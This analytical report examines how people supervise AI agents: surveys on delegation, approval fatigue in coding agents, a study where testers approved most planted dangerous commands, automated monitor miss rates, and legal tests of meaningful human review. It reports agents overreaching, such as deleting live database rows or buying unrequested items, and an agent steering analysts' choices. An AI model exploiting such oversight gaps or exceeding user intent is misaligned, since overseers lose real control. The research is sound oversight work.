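Croud's 69% is high mainly because it counts everyone who would let an agent buy without approval in at least one of ten categories. In each category, from groceries to new insurance, only 21% to 27% would. The combined figure would have been 27% if the same people had said yes every time, and about 94% if each answer had been independent of the others. The actual figure lies between these because different people chose different categories, and adding more categories could only have raised it. For household purchases alone, Croud's result is very close to that of Consumer Reports, although the two surveys seem to conflict.

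People's answers also depend on the examples and conditions in the question. "Once their preferences are set" suggests that the customer has already made the important choices, while making "purchase decisions" suggests that the AI does the choosing. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* reports that most consumers would let agents buy for them with the right guardrails, but each respondent can imagine different guardrails, including an approval prompt.

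In Avaya's survey, the same group of people gave very different answers depending on the question. When the question listed particular jobs, 41% would authorise an AI system in advance to start an eligible refund. When it asked for the most advanced role they currently felt comfortable giving AI, only 6% chose taking pre-approved actions and 2% chose representing them within limits. A refund is appealing because it brings money back, while a "role" sounds like an ongoing commitment. The 8% for purchases also came from a list on which respondents could tick several actions, and people may tick fewer items on a list than they would accept if asked about each one separately.

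Sponsors can influence results without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and the headline. Croud, which helps brands get recommended by AI models, told those brands that consumers would delegate more than they realised. ConsumerAffairs warned its readers about the sponsor, but its opening sentence still gave the 69% figure without the qualifier "at least one category". SEON has the opposite interest because it sells fraud prevention. According to The Paypers, it reported that half of 2,026 American adults were uncomfortable with agents using their card details. TechRadar's headline figure, 84% of Britons worried about giving AI too much control, includes the 23% who would let it do routine tasks unsupervised.

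### What better surveys say about approval

Consumer Reports, which has no agent to sell, asked about five specific financial actions. Discomfort was lowest for switching to cheaper insurance or credit (56%) and moving money between the respondent's own accounts to avoid fees (57%), and highest for applying for a loan or credit card (74%). This roughly fits the Virginia Tech explanation, since customers can move their own money back, while a loan application goes to a lender and may leave them in debt. But the loan also has higher stakes, so this survey can't separate the two reasons either.

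When asked what would make them more comfortable with financial agents, 45% of respondents chose approving each action beforehand, 43% chose being able to undo actions easily, and 47% chose being able to reach a human who could override or stop the agent. Since approval and undo were about equally popular, an undo button might replace some approval prompts, though respondents could choose several options and many may have wanted both. A quarter said that nothing would make them comfortable. Only 1% said they had used such an agent, and most of those described ordinary automation such as scheduled transfers, so almost everyone was imagining the experience.

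*AI Consumer Research*, a survey commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), varied autonomy more systematically. The polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults in April 2026 and showed each of them three versions of an AI service for one financial task. Overall, 36% said they would use a version that only made recommendations, 30% one that acted with their permission each time, and 20% one that acted alone within rules they had set and told them afterwards. Willingness to use the service fell by six percentage points between advice and approved action, and by another ten when the approval step was removed.

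People can be more interested in one service than another and still be more reluctant to let it act alone. Moving money between accounts was the least popular task at every level, and its support fell by a third, from 24% for advice to 16% for independent action. Insurance was the most popular, but its support fell by about half, from 46% to 24%. The reason could be that a poor insurance choice is harder to reverse, since a customer may discover that her new policy is inadequate only when she makes a claim.

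The FCA survey always showed the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have encouraged more caution with each one. It also used reassuring wording, mentioning customer-set rules and a notification after each action. TechRadar's *'Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability'* covers a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 14% of UK consumers were comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI.

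In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Their Human Agency Scale runs from 1, where an agent does the task alone, to 5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the rest.

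These figures come from a question about how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively, though they are often described as the human involvement that workers want. A worker who wants to hand over her invoices might still choose a high level because she expects the agent to get them wrong. A separate question asked how much workers wanted AI to do each task completely. The average answer was favourable for 46% of tasks. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over, and an undo button would not change either reason.

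### What Comet users handed over

Usage data don't rely on hypothetical questions. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity. They classified requests from 100,000 randomly selected users of the agent between July and October 2025, counting only requests where the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. One request could include several tasks, so the percentages in each row of the table can overlap.

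| Type of request | Included searching or analysing | Included a more committing action |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93% searched | 9.5% booked |
| Lodging | 93% searched | 5.5% booked |
| Goods | 72% searched | 5% or fewer bought |
| Investments and banking | 75% analysed investments | 7.8% bought or sold shares |
| Email | 49% searched | 9.6% sent |
| Job search and applications | 57% searched | 66% completed applications |

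The first five rows support the surveys less strongly than they appear to. They show people often asking the agent to look things up and seldom asking it to commit them to anything, but people look at far more flights than they book, with or without an agent. A traveller who asks Comet to compare flights nine times and then to book one is willing to delegate the booking, even though only a tenth of her requests are for bookings.

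The product's design may also have lowered the numbers. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents and their safety features, Comet runs on its own once started, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. A Comet user who wanted the final say could ask for a list of flights and then book one herself. Some of those users might have delegated the booking if Comet had asked for approval first.

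The data also overrepresents enthusiasts. People who had access from the first day, mainly subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, made nine times as many requests per person as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone.

Email allows a closer comparison because people delete and send messages in the same program. About 31% of email requests involved deleting messages or unsubscribing from mailing lists, three times the share that involved sending. This gap is consistent with users being wary of irreversible actions that other people see, since a mistaken deletion is usually private and often recoverable. But users may simply have had more junk to clear than messages to send.

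Job applications don't fit that explanation. An employer sees them, an applicant can't easily take back a bad one, and a job may depend on the result, yet two-thirds of requests in this category included completing them. Applications involve a lot of tedious form-filling, and someone sending dozens may not mind much if one contains a mistake. The category "complete applications" also doesn't distinguish filling in a form from submitting it, so some users may have had the agent fill in the form and then pressed "submit" themselves.

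## How users supervise agents in practice and what their approvals catch

A Comet user who hands over a job application can still watch the browser fill in the form and stop it halfway. Yang and colleagues' data cover what people asked the agent to do, but not how closely they watched it. Coding agents offer better evidence on supervision. They may ask for permission dozens of times a day, each time making the user the visible overseer of one action, and their makers can log the answers.

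Most of the data concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes what she wants in ordinary language, and the agent reads her files, writes code and runs commands on her computer. Until August 2026, it asked for her approval by default before changing a file or running a command, though she could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic both sells the product and publishes the figures, so it has an interest in what they show.

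### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Experienced users let the agent run unattended more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

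Both can rise because approving each action and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. Suppose a new user asks the agent to repair a login page. The agent waits for her approval before each command or edit, so she can refuse an edit she dislikes without interrupting. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches its output, and stops it if it starts rewriting the wrong file. Anthropic interprets the figures this way, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without necessarily approving every action.

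That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users watch closely. A turn without prompts can run longer, leaving more time to interrupt, so the interruption rate per turn could rise even if users paid no more attention per minute. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic points out.

Interruptions show that a user is present, but not that the user would notice a bad command. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

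Anthropic also did not follow one fixed group of people as they gained experience. The comparison covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the report came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have liked autonomy from the start. Everyone also began with approval prompts switched on, so any change from the default could only be towards more autonomy.

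Claude Code also stops on its own, a little like the agents with risk-contingent autonomy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

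### Why nearly every prompt gets a yes

Users who leave permission prompts on approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93% in March, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% by August. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

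An approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch dangerous actions, because it doesn't show which prompts they refuse. Suppose an agent shows 1,000 approval prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who refused 30 prompts at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would usually catch none of the dangerous ones.

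Users' settings reveal more, because avoiding prompts took a deliberate step. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Many of these rules were broad. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can also delete files. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

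Some of this was less reckless than it sounds, because some users presumably followed the advice in the product's documentation. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends switching off the checks only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can do little harm to anything outside.

Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

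In the survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That is a sensible way to deal with too many prompts if dangerous requests look different from safe ones, but often they don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents, so a user could read the whole prompt and still not know what she was allowing.

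According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval prompts in commercial agents typically show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a comparison of a file before and after an edit. Permission prompts had similar problems before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few people paid attention to, or understood, permission screens when installing software.

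### What 1,053 testers caught

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the project only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

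The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

The table converts those counts into what would happen to 100 dangerous actions.

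| | Automated check blocks | Automated check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refuses | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Person approves | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

Eighty-six of the 100 would go ahead if only a person reviewed them, compared with 11 if only the automated check did. If either could veto an action, 10 would go ahead, so adding the person would stop only one more. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Six refusals is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the result gives little reason to expect an inattentive user to catch what the check misses.

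Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could reflect who the testers were, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the swap was random.

But even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session can't be the main problem. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. The remedy depends on the cause, since fewer prompts would help a tired user but not one who can't tell what a command does.

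A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% instead of 89%, so it also matters how often the check blocks harmless actions. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, if the 100 dangerous actions were mixed with 10,000 harmless ones, the check would also stop about 40 harmless ones. The agent would usually then look for another way to do the job, so the user might lose a little time without seeing a prompt.

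### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose agent could delete her company's customer database with one command has more reason to read requests before approving them, and she knows which folders matter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment like the testers'. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for people doing important work.

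The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught may not be far below what regular users would catch. The testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, so it should have been easier to catch. They also had only one session to grow careless, whereas a regular user has hundreds. People working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

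Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action (at the level of deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode.

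These users had their own work at stake, but they chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may differ from those who don't. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, which makes auto mode look safer than it is. Auto mode could also look less safe than it is if the most careful people keep manual approval.

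Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If auto mode sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, the two modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm. Even in manual mode, a person may not have seen the harmful action, because users could keep their broad rules for shell commands and Python programs, and any action those rules covered would have run without a prompt.

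The automated check's miss rate varies widely between tests. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the check missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and more than a third of actions fell outside its scope.

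The tester study gives good evidence that routinely clicking approve catches very little, but weaker evidence about how much the automated check catches in everyday work. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Fewer prompts in plainer words

People caught much more in an experiment that used everyday language and a short list of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

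One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of those that went too far, over four times the testers' rate. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including the recipient or the amount of money, and more than a third of the prompts needed a closer check. The testers, by contrast, had to spot one bad command in a long run of ordinary ones. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a participant who bought the lounge pass may have wanted it. Most participants (88%) approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

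In another group, an automated reviewer let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went too far, but participants approved 46% of the 7. Claude Code's auto mode also sometimes asks the user after it has blocked an action, so that part of its protection still depends on the user's decision.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Setting the rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

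Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between groups, even though the rule-writers had blocked the least. Their sense of control was a poor indicator of how well they supervised. The groups are not perfectly comparable because Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after random assignment. That group did worse than the automated reviewer, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

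### Approving the plan instead

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject a plan that isn't dangerous because they have thought of something better or want one step changed, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that they review plans thirteen times as well.

Plans also cover the decisions that users keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer has an opinion on a plan to replace the login page, but she has little reason to object to a command that renames a temporary file, because she has delegated that kind of decision to the agent.

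In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested with 248 participants whether involvement in planning makes people better judges of an agent. An agent wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill or setting an alarm, and carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent worked, some could do both, and some neither.

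Involvement didn't significantly change how much participants trusted the agent, and it didn't generally help them tell when to trust it. In all four groups, about 65% of their judgements on whether to trust the execution matched its actual result. But those who could edit the plan were less confident about it, and those who reviewed the steps were less confident about the execution. Involvement also meant more mental work.

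| What the participant could do | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Neither edit the plan nor review the steps | 54% |
| Review the steps | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These differences are not statistically significant, and the averages combine effects in opposite directions. In the currency exchange task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent would carry out only one of them. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got one. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and participants who could edit it sometimes introduced errors. Their success rates were 75% and 82%, compared with 95% and 89% for those who couldn't edit it. Reviewing the steps helped most when planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success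 rose from around 5% to over 20%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

On the three tasks with flawed plans, between 79% and 97% of participants who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it. He and colleagues count every one of these answers as misplaced trust. That is too harsh for the credit-card bill, where trust was reasonable because the flawed plan still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. Their measure is too lenient for the Japan trip, where it counts trust in a good plan as correct although the agent nearly always carried the plan out wrongly. The currency exchange is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because at least 80% trusted a plan that could not work as written.

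The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, so its error rates are out of date. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could look just as plausible, and people would have less practice finding them.

People reviewing an agent's plan may also have adopted the agent's opinion. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts worked with Claude Code on a study of a fictional farm programme. For each of four choices of method, the researchers had the agent argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the option it argued for in 86% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Their approval was hardly an independent check, although they weren't missing errors, since both options were defensible. About half of those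 who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected mostly their own judgement.

### What the change of default reveals

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, unless a setting overrides it.

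The change shows that Anthropic considered automated checks good enough to replace most prompts, and presumably that it expected customers to tolerate them. It is much weaker evidence of what users want. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users, 600 never touch the settings, 200 choose manual approval and 200 choose auto mode. While manual approval is the default, 20% of them use auto mode. Once the default changes, 80% do, even though no one's preference has changed. A rise in automated checking after August is therefore not evidence of a rise in acceptance. Similarly, some of the new users in the February figures who approved every action had probably never looked for the setting.

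Employers can also choose for their staff. Garner Health, one of the customers in Anthropic's August report, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

It would be more informative to know how many people try auto mode and then go back to manual approval, or how users who had set a different default responded when Anthropic offered them the switch. The August report came out a week before the change, so it couldn't include either figure. Some people would probably go back, since 22% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

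The best evidence so far that users accept more autonomy comes from before August, when they had to take deliberate steps to avoid prompts and a majority did so at least once. But many of these users chose to have no check at all, so their behavior shows impatience with prompts more clearly than confidence in an automated check. Their alternatives were also limited. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to frequent prompts, an automated reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

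## Apparent and actual human involvement

A developer who approves a command without reading it knows she didn't read it, but people affected by someone else's review usually know much less about what the reviewer did. For example, a job applicant might answer an employer's online questions and get a rejection email signed by a recruiter. The email would look the same whether the recruiter read her answers, glanced at a low score, or never opened her file.

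*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between whether a human is in the loop, meaning roughly that someone has a real say in individual decisions, and whether a human appears to be. The paper names each combination of the two.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
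| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that once had a function and is now kept as decoration, such as the shutter click of a phone camera with no mechanical shutter.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, contains an example of manifest humanity. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, but an HR manager reviews the record and decides whether to issue a warning. The guidance also describes a video service that recommends films based on what a customer has watched. This is full automation because no person picks the films, and few viewers would think otherwise.

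The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, describes a case where human involvement is only apparent. A hiring manager uses software that labels candidates red, amber or green. He has been trained to review them all, but in practice he concentrates on the green ones and rejects the red ones after only a glance, without exercising his own judgement.

A driverless shuttle is faux automation if its passengers think it operates without human help while a remote assistant tells it how to get past obstacles. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use older examples. In 2019, Kiwibot's food delivery robots in Berkeley seemed to navigate on their own, but workers in Colombia were sending them directions every five to ten seconds.

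### What counts as being in the loop

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider a human to be in the loop when a machine does the initial sorting of cases and a person exercises "some degree of meaningful influence" over what happens in particular ones. The influence can be as slight as moving a case up a queue or as strong as overturning the result. Designing the system doesn't count, because a designer doesn't decide individual cases. The overseer can also be the person affected, as when a user approves her own agent's commands.

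On this definition, a person with no authority is outside the loop. An example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who tells a driver that her insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. The driver may think a good argument would help, but the clerk couldn't change the outcome even if it persuaded him.

A reviewer who may override the machine but never does is harder to classify, because the definition is unclear about whether the human must use influence or only have it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also write that what matters is that the human *has* meaningful discretion. Suppose a lender's system refuses 1,000 loan applications, and a reviewer who could reverse any of them confirms all 1,000. She may have studied every file and found every refusal correct, clicked "confirm" every few seconds, or disagreed with some refusals but confirmed them because reversals annoy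 her manager. Her record is the same in each case, but only the careful reviewer had meaningful influence, because she would have reversed a refusal if it had been wrong.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, proposes a stricter test. He calls a system quasi-automated if people merely rubber-stamp its decisions, and lists seven things to check:

- how much time the person has
- how well qualified they are
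- how much support they get
- whether they see all the relevant information
- how far they must adapt to the system instead of the reverse
- how much legal liability they bear
- whether they have authority to change decisions and regularly do so

Heavy liability is a warning sign for Wagner, because the person may be there mainly to take the blame.

The lender's reviewer fails the last check no matter how carefully she worked. But a reversal rate, like the approval rates for coding agents, can't by itself distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, so the other checks help. If she had eight seconds per file and saw only a score, we could be fairly confident that she wasn't reviewing the files.

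Wagner's discussion of border police shows how a power to override can go unused. An algorithm flags air passengers, and officers can in theory ignore a flag. Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because police forces use the resulting searches to find out whether the algorithm works. His evidence is thin. He cites conversations with knowledgeable people and an estimate that EU border guards have 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller, but that estimate isn't about algorithmic flags.

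A more direct method would be to plant some wrong decisions among the real ones and count how many the reviewer reverses, much as Anthropic did with its professional testers.

A person can also be in the loop without overseeing well. A loan officer who overturns scores on a whim has a lot of influence over particular cases. If borrowers knew about him, he would belong under manifest humanity, but his visible oversight would still be ineffective.

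### The token-gesture standard

European regulators and courts have had to decide when a human's involvement is real, because legal rights depend on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An employer or bank might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision.

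Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which Wagner and Brennan-Marquez et al. both quote, rules this out. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The lender's reviewer has the authority, so her case depends on whether the way she works could have led to a different result.

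Uber defended its human review process in a Dutch case about drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the judgment, Uber said that a risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand after a fraud signal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to before deciding on permanent deactivation. Turner (2023) explains that the ruling overturned the lower court's decision on this point and treated the deactivations as solely automated. A company that relies on human reviewers therefore needs evidence of what they do.

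The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in December 2023 by looking at how often people followed a machine. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced scores that banks used to decide whether to lend. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that because a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", the court treated the score itself as the automated decision, even if bank staff were involved. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges took this description from the referring court. Such near-total agreement shows that a borrower with a low score had very little chance of a different answer from a human, but, like the 1,000 confirmed refusals, it doesn't show whether the people involved were careful.

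UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance applies this test to each decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and a human must be involved before the decision takes effect. Dutch guidance from July 2025 also requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who sees only those inputs has little reason to disagree with the algorithm's output.

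The ICO looked at employers that use automated recruitment tools and found that most thought their managers were meaningfully involved, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice. It doesn't say how many employers "most" refers to. It also found that involvement could vary within one round of hiring, where a manager might consider the successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate on her score alone. These two candidates belong in different cells of the table, even though the job, software and manager were the same.

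### The argument against a mismatch

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that it is harmful in itself for appearance and reality to differ, whichever way round. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. People decide whether to use a system, what to tell it and how to challenge it partly according to whether they think a human makes the decisions.
2. When appearance and reality differ, many people will be wrong about this.
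3. They will therefore make choices they wouldn't have made with accurate information.
4. They will also challenge decisions in ways that can't succeed, or blame the wrong cause.
5. Citizens need to know how far an area of life is already automated, and how well the automation works, to debate whether to automate it. A mismatch hides this from them.

In Li, Lai and Wang's pooled results, people accepted AI systems only slightly less than humans doing the same job, so learning who really decides might often change their acceptance very little. It matters more when people reveal something private, because they may tell a machine things they would keep from a stranger. In 2017, users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, were dismayed to learn that human workers were transcribing receipts they thought a machine was reading. Receipts can reveal private details, such as where someone spent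 the night.

The second step depends on whether the appearance of human involvement fools anyone. Siri has a human-sounding voice, but hardly anyone thinks a person is speaking. The clerk at the motor vehicle office also misleads nobody if he starts by explaining that he can't change the rules. The driver is then dealing with a fully automated system whose decisions are delivered by a human. So this kind of harm comes from letting people believe that a powerless human has power, not from the human's presence alone.

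If the second step holds, the third follows for anyone who cares about the difference. An Expensify user who would have blacked out a hotel's name for a human reader has lost the chance to do so.

The fourth step works differently in the two mismatched cells. With skeuomorphic humanity, people plead with someone who can't help. With faux automation, they may blame the software for a human's mistake. For example, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention social media users who think software removed their posts when a human moderator did. Those users might demand less automation even though more of it would have solved their problem.

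One could object that people fail to get decisions changed because they have no route of appeal, and that the mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement has little to do with it. A bank that openly leaves every decision to software and considers no complaints is no easier to challenge than one with a powerless clerk. The ICO describes a bank whose software sets credit limits with no human review unless the customer challenges the result. If that review is real, its customers have a better chance of changing a decision than the driver at the counter.

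This objection narrows the fourth step but does not defeat it, because a false appearance of human involvement can stop people from using the safeguards available to them. The safeguards for solely automated decisions include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. An applicant who thinks a recruiter has already judged her has no reason to ask for a human. The employer may not offer one either if it also wrongly believes that a recruiter judged her.

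In August 2026, it was made public that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber nearly €825 million. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber was fined for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with poor customer ratings, and for not telling drivers enough about how it made such decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. Given the Kraków case, an obvious question is how often those people disagree with the software.

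The fifth step may hold even if public debate doesn't rely on users' impressions. Regulators, researchers and journalists can look behind the interface, and journalists exposed several of the cases in *Strange Loops*, but the ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that a mismatch can also mislead the organisation running the system. If a legislator had asked those employers whether they automated their hiring decisions, most would have answered no in good faith. Faux automation can instead lead people to underestimate human involvement. A city council that watched Kiwibot's robots cross a campus might have concluded that such machines no longer needed people, and overlooked the workers, who earned less than $2 an hour.

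Brennan-Marquez and colleagues make a conceptual argument with illustrations and don't measure any of these effects. They can therefore explain how a mismatch might distort public opinion, but not how often or how much it does.

### Whether a symbolic human can be justified

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that appearances can have value of their own. They point to judicial recusal. American judges must step aside if they are biased or merely appear to be, because people would otherwise lose faith in the court even when its rulings were fair. By analogy, one might argue that a visible human makes an automated decision more legitimate, even if the human does nothing.

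Recusal rules require judges to appear impartial as well as be impartial, so they don't support relying on appearance alone. A judge who has taken a bribe can't stay on the case because he looks honest. Applied to automated decisions, the same principle would require the human to be both visible and involved. That favours manifest humanity, which meets both conditions, and also counts against faux automation, where the human's involvement is hidden, since a conscientious reviewer whom nobody knows about does nothing for public confidence.

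A better defence is that a symbolic human helps people get used to a new technology. If an automated system is accurate but people refuse to use it unless they see a human involved, showing them one may benefit them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think this can justify the arrangement in the short to medium term, but not permanently. The argument assumes that showing a human makes people more willing to use the system, which researchers have tested in experiments.

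The phone camera's click is weak support for this defence because it accurately signals that someone has taken a photo, whereas a reviewer who reviews nothing gives people a false belief about their own case. A crosswalk button that isn't connected to the lights is a closer parallel. It may make the wait more bearable, and the false belief does the pedestrian almost no harm. But if a symbolic recruiter calms a rejected candidate in the same way, she may miss her chance to contest the rejection.

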